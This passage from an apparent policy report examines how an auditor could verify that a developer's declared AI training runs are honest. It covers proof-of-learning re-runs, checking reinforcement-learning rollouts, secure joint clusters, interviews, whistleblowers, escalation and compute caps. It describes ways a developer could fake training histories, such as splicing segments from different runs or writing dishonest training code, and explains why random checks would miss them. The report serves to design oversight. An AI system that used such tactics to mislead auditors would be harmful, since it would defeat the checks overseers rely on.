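An auditor who finds a mislabelled run should look for others like it. IAASA suggests identifying every item that shares a feature with the errors and extending the checks to all of them. For training runs, the shared feature might be the team, the starting checkpoint or the environment software.

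### Re-running part of a training run

To test whether a selected run did what the ledger claims, the auditor can repeat a small part of it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed the basic method so that developers could prove they had trained a model. The developer saves checkpoints every $k$ updates and records the data and settings for each update. The verifier loads a checkpoint $W_t$, performs the next $k$ updates and compares the result $W'_{t+k}$ with the developer's own checkpoint $W_{t+k}$. The segment passes if

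$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \le \delta$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ allows for small differences.

The allowance is necessary because chips introduce tiny variations into the arithmetic, and these build up over a run. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on small image classifiers, using a scale on which two separately trained models are a distance of 1 apart. Repeating a single update gave a result about 0.001 from the original. Repeating a whole run, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, gave a model about 0.96 away, almost as far as a separately trained one. Forcing the software to use repeatable operations reduced that distance to 0.57 for one model but didn't help with a larger one. An auditor therefore has to check short segments instead of repeating the whole run.

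Jia and colleagues' verifier checks the segments where the weights changed most, since a fabricated history is more likely to contain large jumps. *SciCheck* picks segments at random and measures the error relative to how far the weights moved in that segment. An auditor could combine the two methods.

Most experiments start from an existing model, so the auditor has to verify that model too. Jia and colleagues require a "chain of trust", in which the proof for a new model comes with the proof for the model it started from. If hundreds of experiments share a base model, the auditor only has to verify the base once.

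Suppose the developer recorded the suspect run as a pretraining ablation on 4.1 trillion tokens. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints and trains the first on the text the developer says was used between them. If the run was really reinforcement learning, the result should be far from the second checkpoint.

A pass means that the declared code and data can turn one checkpoint into the next. Baker and colleagues point out that the auditor also needs to know that the developer couldn't have produced the same records another way. For example, a developer might join segments from different runs into one history. Only the joins would be false, so random checks would rarely find them. In a history of 2,750 segments with one false join, ten random checks would have a 0.4% chance of finding it. Tests that need little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, work better when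 run on every segment.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes another test that needs little compute. Models briefly overfit to the examples they have just seen, so a checkpoint should predict them unusually well. For the supposed ablation, the auditor could compare the checkpoint's predictions on the latest declared text with its predictions on the text scheduled to come next. If the checkpoint does no better on the latest text, it probably never trained on that text. Choi and colleagues also have developers commit to the random seed before training, which makes it harder to choose convenient data afterwards. Their procedures caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research, but Baker and colleagues warn that the tests are heuristic and that someone may find new attacks.

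The training code could also be dishonest. It might, for instance, ignore the declared data and load weights that the developer had prepared earlier. Baker and colleagues would require the developer to divide its code into parts that fit the standard form of gradient-based training:

$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i), \qquad g_i = \nabla_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i))$$

Here $f_{W_i}$ is the model, $X_i$ the data for update $i$, $L$ the loss, $g_i$ the gradient, and $u$ a short rule that turns gradients into a change in the weights. The auditor's own program connects these parts and can calculate the gradient independently. Common reinforcement learning algorithms fit this form too. This arrangement helps the auditor identify the kind of training, because any reward that affects the weights should appear in the loss or in the data the loss uses.

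### Why reinforcement learning is harder to repeat

A developer can fix the order of pretraining data before the run starts, but can't do this in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data during training. Baker and colleagues note that this rules out one of the strongest defences against fabricated training histories, a data order that the auditor knows to be random. They suggest checking instead that the developer didn't generate the data in a way that would help it fake a history.

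The auditor can divide the check into three parts. In the first, the auditor takes the saved rollouts and their rewards as given and repeats only the weight update. At INTELLECT-3's rate, a full update takes about 200 GPU-hours. If generation and training split the GPU-hours as they did for Olmo 3, the training part takes at most about 60.

Next, the auditor runs the scoring program on a sample of the rollouts and compares the rewards. This is simple if the program tests code, but harder if another model does the scoring.

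The remaining part, checking that the model really produced the rollouts, is the most difficult. Baker and colleagues list six reasons why the same model might give different answers to the same prompt:

- The software chooses words partly at random.
- In some models, the processing of one prompt depends on the others in its batch.
- Rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers.
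- Systems differ in how they treat numbers that are too large to store.
- Systems also differ in how they round.
- Hardware occasionally makes mistakes.

They think all six have fairly simple solutions, such as recording random seeds, repeating whole batches and using whole-number arithmetic, so exact repetition should be possible. But these solutions could slow a developer's normal work or require it to change its software.

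Agent rollouts are harder to reproduce. A single different word early in a rollout can lead to a different tool call, which changes every later step, and a web search may return different results a month later. The auditor can avoid both problems by giving the saved text and tool responses to the checkpoint, rather than generating the rollout again, and comparing the probability it assigns to each of the model's words with the probability logged at the time. Small numerical differences then stay small. The ledger has to record which version of the model wrote each rollout, since some systems train on rollouts from slightly older versions.

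This wouldn't prove that the tool responses were genuine. To check them, the auditor could restart a few environments and repeat the recorded actions. That should work for software tasks stored inside the data centre, but often won't work for tasks that used the live web.

### Examining code without taking it away

Developers are unlikely to hand over their weights, data and settings, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) acknowledges in its plan for verifying large training runs. The auditor could instead run its tests on these in one of the jointly secured clusters that Baker and colleagues propose. The auditor provides and operates the chips there, so the developer can't tamper with the tests. The developer controls everything that leaves the room, including people, storage devices and radio signals, so the auditor can't take its secrets.

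The facility wouldn't have to be large. If each of 300 selected runs took 200 GPU-hours to check, the total would be 60,000 GPU-hours, or 0.06% of the example developer's yearly research compute. 64 GPUs could finish the checks in about 39 days. Building a facility that both sides trust is harder. Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order". They expect most of the verification methods they reviewed to need years of development, though they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

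An audit of one company could begin more simply, with the auditor reading the code on the developer's premises and supervising the re-runs on servers chosen at random just before each test. The auditor would then have to trust the developer's hardware, which may be reasonable for a company but probably wouldn't be for a rival state.

The parties also have to agree on how much the auditor can report. An automated test could release only a pass or a fail, which reveals almost nothing but makes a failure hard to investigate. A human auditor can follow up on odd results but will remember what the code contained. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do this work, because someone can erase their memory afterwards. Agents have become much better at long software tasks since then, so the idea is more practical. The parties would still have to agree on whose model to use, and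 a developer might not want a competitor's model reading its code.

### Asking the people who ran the experiment

The auditor can interview the people involved in an experiment to learn why the developer ran it, which re-running the code can't show. The auditor can then compare their answers with the plan that the developer hashed before the run. Someone who ran a real ablation should be able to say what they compared, which result they expected and what the team decided afterwards. The auditor should ask soon after selecting the run, because even honest people forget the details of an experiment from ten months earlier. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of agreed questions to protect trade secrets.

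A whistleblower can report a run that the sample missed. But employees may not know that the ledger misdescribes their work, so Baker and colleagues propose letting them privately read the declarations about their own projects. The developer would also regularly send relevant staff to the auditor's office for visits of equal length, so that managers couldn't tell who had reported something. Rewards could help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to. Paying only for confirmed reports would discourage false ones.

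These methods work best when many people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A single experiment may involve only a few people, and a developer could choose them for their loyalty. Others on the team might repeat a false explanation because they believe it.

AI research agents further reduce the number of witnesses. If agents designed and ran an experiment, as they did in *Athanor*, there may be nobody to interview except the person who approved the budget. The agents' instructions and logs would be the best evidence of the experiment's purpose, so the developer should keep them with the ledger entry. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of training AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that training, but the people who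 removed it could become whistleblowers.

### When an entry stays unexplained

Some checks will end without a clear answer. If 1% of honest runs failed a test or lacked records, a sample of 300 would include about three such runs, so the parties need to agree on an acceptable rate of false alarms. Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses, which the parties could adapt to a single developer.

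Suppose the auditor repeats a segment of the suspect run and gets weights far from the declared checkpoint. The auditor would first ask for an explanation, since the developer may have supplied the wrong version of the code or forgotten to record a change in settings. The developer should have to answer by a deadline and preserve all the run's checkpoints, rollouts and logs in the meantime. Arms control agreements often give such questions to a permanent commission of experts from both sides, and a similar panel could settle technical disputes here.

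If the explanation fails, the auditor would investigate everything connected with the run. This could mean examining all of the team's runs from that year instead of a sample, and interviewing more of its members. The investigation would also take up the developer's time, which gives the developer a reason to keep good records.

The auditor could then ask for more access than the rules normally allow. Tests that had reported only a pass or a fail might also report details of the mismatch. Baker and colleagues would let the developer's relevant employees inspect the declarations before the auditor reads the code directly, because direct reading compromises confidentiality the most.

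A temporary halt is for extreme cases, when the suspected training might still be running or its results might soon be used. Stopping all of the example developer's chips for a week would take away 1.9 million GPU-hours, worth about $3 million to $6 million at the rental prices used earlier. Stopping only the 480 chips that the team used would cost $120,000 to $240,000. The parties could first halt those chips and any job that started from the run's checkpoints, and extend the halt only if the auditor found signs of the same work elsewhere. The agreement should also state what evidence would end the halt, so that the auditor can't keep a developer idle indefinitely on a suspicion.

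If the evidence stays ambiguous even then, Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty, or one imposed with some probability. Otherwise, a developer could commit a large violation through a series of smaller ones, each too unclear to punish. A proportionate penalty might be to count the unexplained GPU-hours against the developer's allowance for experiments the following year.

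## Limiting experimental compute when inspection is not enough

An auditor who examines 300 selections a year has only a 27% chance of finding a lone agentic run of 50,000 GPU-hours. If the parties can't accept the risk of missing such a run, they can restrict the experiments. There seem to be no published limits designed for a ban on agentic training, but proposals to slow AI development in general contain some similar ideas.

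### A yearly cap

Suppose the parties cap the example developer's experimental pool at 30 million GPU-hours a year instead of 55 million. The auditor would then need 55 selections instead of 100 to be certain of selecting the suspect run. The cap would achieve little else, because the suspect run would still take up only 1.8% of the pool, and a developer that wanted it would drop its least promising ablations first. To make the run impossible, the parties would have to set the cap below 550,000 GPU-hours, which would end nearly all research.

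A cap on experimental compute would mostly slow honest research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to $L^{0.55} C^{0.45}$, where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is research compute. If $C$ is the experimental pool, cutting it from 55 million to 30 million GPU-hours slows progress by 24%, though the exponents are rough estimates. A cap also gives the developer a reason to record experiments as data generation or final runs, so the auditor would have to check those categories more closely.

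Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap for a different purpose, to slow AI progress. They would limit "capabilities R&D", meaning any work that helps make AI more capable, to 15% of a company's compute, down from 64% in their example. They estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year.

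Dean and Larsen (2026) admit in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that experimental compute is hard to define. In the fuller web version, they argue that their basic accounting method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for slowing a company down, but 6% of the example developer's compute is 6 million GPU-hours, enough for ten suspect runs.

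### A size limit for each chain

The parties could instead limit individual experiments. Suppose no experimental chain may use more than 50,000 GPU-hours, counted from the finished base model, or from random weights for a pretraining experiment. Final runs would be exempt if the developer declared them before they started. If the example developer carried out the following runs as experiments, the limit would forbid the last four:

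| Run | GPU-hours | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| *Glasseek*, search agent | 1,536 | Yes |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, one coding run | 4,100 | Yes |
| ScaleRL, one of the larger ablations | 16,000 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1, last stage | 41,000 | Yes |
| ScaleRL, largest run | 100,000 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 101,000 | No |
| Olmo 3, continued run | 113,000 | No |
| Suspect run | 550,000 | No |

The main advantage of a compute limit is that an auditor can find a breach from chip-hours and checkpoint hashes, without working out what kind of training took place. A run that breaks the limit is a breach even if the developer calls it a pretraining ablation.

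The limit does not prevent developers from training smaller agents. The pool has room for 1,100 chains of 50,000 GPU-hours each, and a random sample is no more likely to include a forbidden chain than it would be without the limit.

The 50,000 GPU-hour limit would also forbid ScaleRL's largest run, which was a genuine experiment. Researchers who had to stop there would sometimes choose a method that looks better only at small compute budgets, and discover the mistake in an expensive final run. The parties could reduce this risk by allowing larger experiments if the auditor inspects each one.

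### Counting chains correctly

The size limit works only if the auditor joins jobs into chains correctly. Even if nobody at the company tried to split the suspect run, hardware failures would interrupt it about 19 times, leaving 20 jobs averaging 27,500 GPU-hours, most of them within the limit. An auditor who checked jobs one at a time would find the few that were too large and miss the several hundred thousand GPU-hours in the others.

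As when tracing products, the auditor should count only the compute on the path that led to each experiment, not the compute in the whole tree. But that path includes the training behind any checkpoint that several experiments share. If the limit were 50,000 GPU-hours and that training took 48,000, each team that started from the checkpoint could add only 2,000. A sensible exception would restart the count at zero once the auditor has inspected the shared checkpoint.

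The auditor also has to decide whether training one model on another's data links their chains. R1's last stage is within the limit in the table because its weights don't descend from R1-Zero's. If training data from R1-Zero counted as a link, the total would be 142,000 GPU-hours. For this audit, the count should include the GPU-hours spent training any uninspected model whose rollouts the developer used. Otherwise, the developer could reset the count to zero by training a fresh copy of the base model on those rollouts. For a merged model, the auditor should add up the GPU-hours in all its parents' chains.

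### Approval before agentic training

The hashed plans described earlier only record what a developer intends to do. An advance approval rule would stop the developer from starting any reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks until the auditor or a joint panel agrees. Since the promise forbids most such training, the developer would mainly request approval for exceptions, such as mathematics with a calculator or a safety experiment.

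Approval would settle borderline cases before anyone used compute on them, and the developer could no longer claim it thought a run was allowed. It would do much less against deliberate deception, because a developer that labels a forbidden run as something else would not ask for approval. The auditor would still have to find that run by inspection.

The main burden on researchers is waiting for approval. A rough estimate from Olmo 3's figures suggests that the example developer might do about 12,000 runs a year involving reinforcement learning. If one in ten used multi-step tasks, the panel would receive about five requests every working day. A researcher who waited three days before each of 20 successive experiments would lose two months. The panel should therefore approve whole series of experiments at once, with fixed tasks and tools and a maximum number of GPU-hours for each series.

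### A separate cluster

The parties could also confine approved agentic training to a separate cluster, where the auditor has network taps, logs of every weight update and access to rollouts. It would make sense to run all other reinforcement learning there too, because it is hard to tell apart from agentic training. Developers would then have no good reason to update a model using scores of its own attempts anywhere else.

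If reinforcement learning took the same share of the example developer's experimental pool as it did of Olmo 3's development compute, it would use about 10 million GPU-hours a year, or roughly 1,200 chips running continuously. The auditor could monitor those chips far more closely than it could monitor all 11,400.

A forbidden run could still take place on the other 10,200 chips under a false label. Scher and Thiergart describe a physical restriction that might help, in which groups of, for example, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but only enough external bandwidth for the text that inference requires. The suspect run sent 64 gigabytes of weights to each rollout copy every 25 minutes, or about 43 megabytes a second, so a tight limit could stop a similar run from spreading across groups. But a small agentic run could fit inside one group, which can supply about 50,000 GPU-hours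 in 16 days. The restriction would also slow any pretraining experiment that needs more than 128 chips, so it suits servers for data generation and evaluation better than those for experiments.

Honest researchers would sometimes have to wait for the separate cluster while chips elsewhere sat idle. Even so, the cluster and the size limit look like better choices for this audit than a yearly cap, because each gives the auditor a simpler test. A cap mostly takes compute away from permitted research.

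### Anthropic's delay

A recent delay at Anthropic illustrates how much research can continue when a developer holds back only its largest run. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, and *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the delay applied to pretraining rather than to all research and development.

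The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its computer model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate assumes that other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Tadepalli's account of research suggests why the effect could be so small. Researchers come up with ideas and use compute to test them, and they don't have to stop doing either because one pretraining run starts late. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) also find a modest delay from another of Amodei's proposals, that companies wait before using a new model for AI research. They too use the AI Futures Project's model, and they attribute the small effect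 to research continuing with the best model already in use.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a company can fall behind competitors on one model while its research barely slows. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety-related work. This reassignment could slow its capabilities research further.

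Anthropic announced the delay publicly, and nothing about it suggests concealment. The delay is relevant because a rule against large pretraining runs would still allow the same research. If the example developer postponed all its final runs for six weeks and used the chips for experiments, the experimental pool would gain about 1.4 million GPU-hours, enough for two suspect runs.

A limit on how well base models predict text would leave a similar gap. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on this measure, called perplexity. As Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, he acknowledges that the measure doesn't account for advances made outside pretraining.

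### Proposals to restrict research itself

Some proposals would therefore restrict AI research as well as large training runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a much more detailed draft two years later. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition with these limits on training:

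| Size of run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only techniques on an approved list |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

Developers would have to submit their code and data before a run that needs approval. The coalition's technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance, so researchers wouldn't have to apply again for each one. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

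These limits are measured in FLOP, which makes them looser than they look for reinforcement learning, because it runs at low utilisation. At the 5% to 20% utilisation given in Denain and Wu's main text, 10^23 FLOP takes between 140,000 and 560,000 H100-hours. At 5%, the suspect run would fall just under the post-training ban, though it would still need approval. The coding run in *Correctness vs Efficiency* probably wouldn't need approval, and sixteen H100s outside any monitored facility could supply its 4,100 GPU-hours in 11 days.

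The draft covers small runs partly by restricting research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues suggest enforcing this by interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, so governments might be able to follow a significant fraction of them. They acknowledge that a project with a few people and ordinary hardware would be harder to detect.

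An agreement with one developer could include an embedded auditor, who might attend research meetings and read experiment plans. It could also forbid teams from working on rewarding models for multi-step tasks. This ban would cover runs far below any practical size limit, but the auditor would have to judge what a team was trying to learn, which is much harder than measuring how many GPU-hours it used.

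### Objections to limits

Even Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea". IFP, an American think tank, points out that slower AI progress could mean slower economic growth and later cures for diseases. It proposes an "if-then" approach that would give companies incentives to move resources out of certain kinds of automated AI research only once those activities passed a risk threshold. The parties to this audit could likewise start with inspection and add limits on experimental compute only if too many runs remained unexplained.

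Limits could also harm safety research. A team studying whether agents learn to cheat as training grows may need a large agentic run, which the size limit would forbid. Larsen and Dean count work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities research, so their cap would restrict it too. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition exempt safety evaluations. For a single developer, an exemption would be safer if it applied only on the monitored cluster, since the developer could otherwise label a forbidden run "safety research".

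Another objection is that whoever approves experiments gains power over a company and learns its plans. The danger is greater in an international agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They argue that without an agreement, superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, and it hardly applies to an audit of one company. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. An approval panel could include members from both sides, decide by a deadline and allow appeals.

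Any fixed limit will also weaken as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If the trend held for agentic reinforcement learning, which is uncertain, 50,000 GPU-hours would achieve as much after one year as 150,000 do now, which is about the size of DeepSeek-R1's published training. After two years, they would achieve as much as 450,000 do now.

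To keep the limit equally strict, the parties would have to lower it to about 17,000 GPU-hours after one year and 5,600 after two. The second limit would forbid ordinary research such as ScaleRL's 16,000-hour ablations. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A yearly review could be too slow to respond to another jump of that size.
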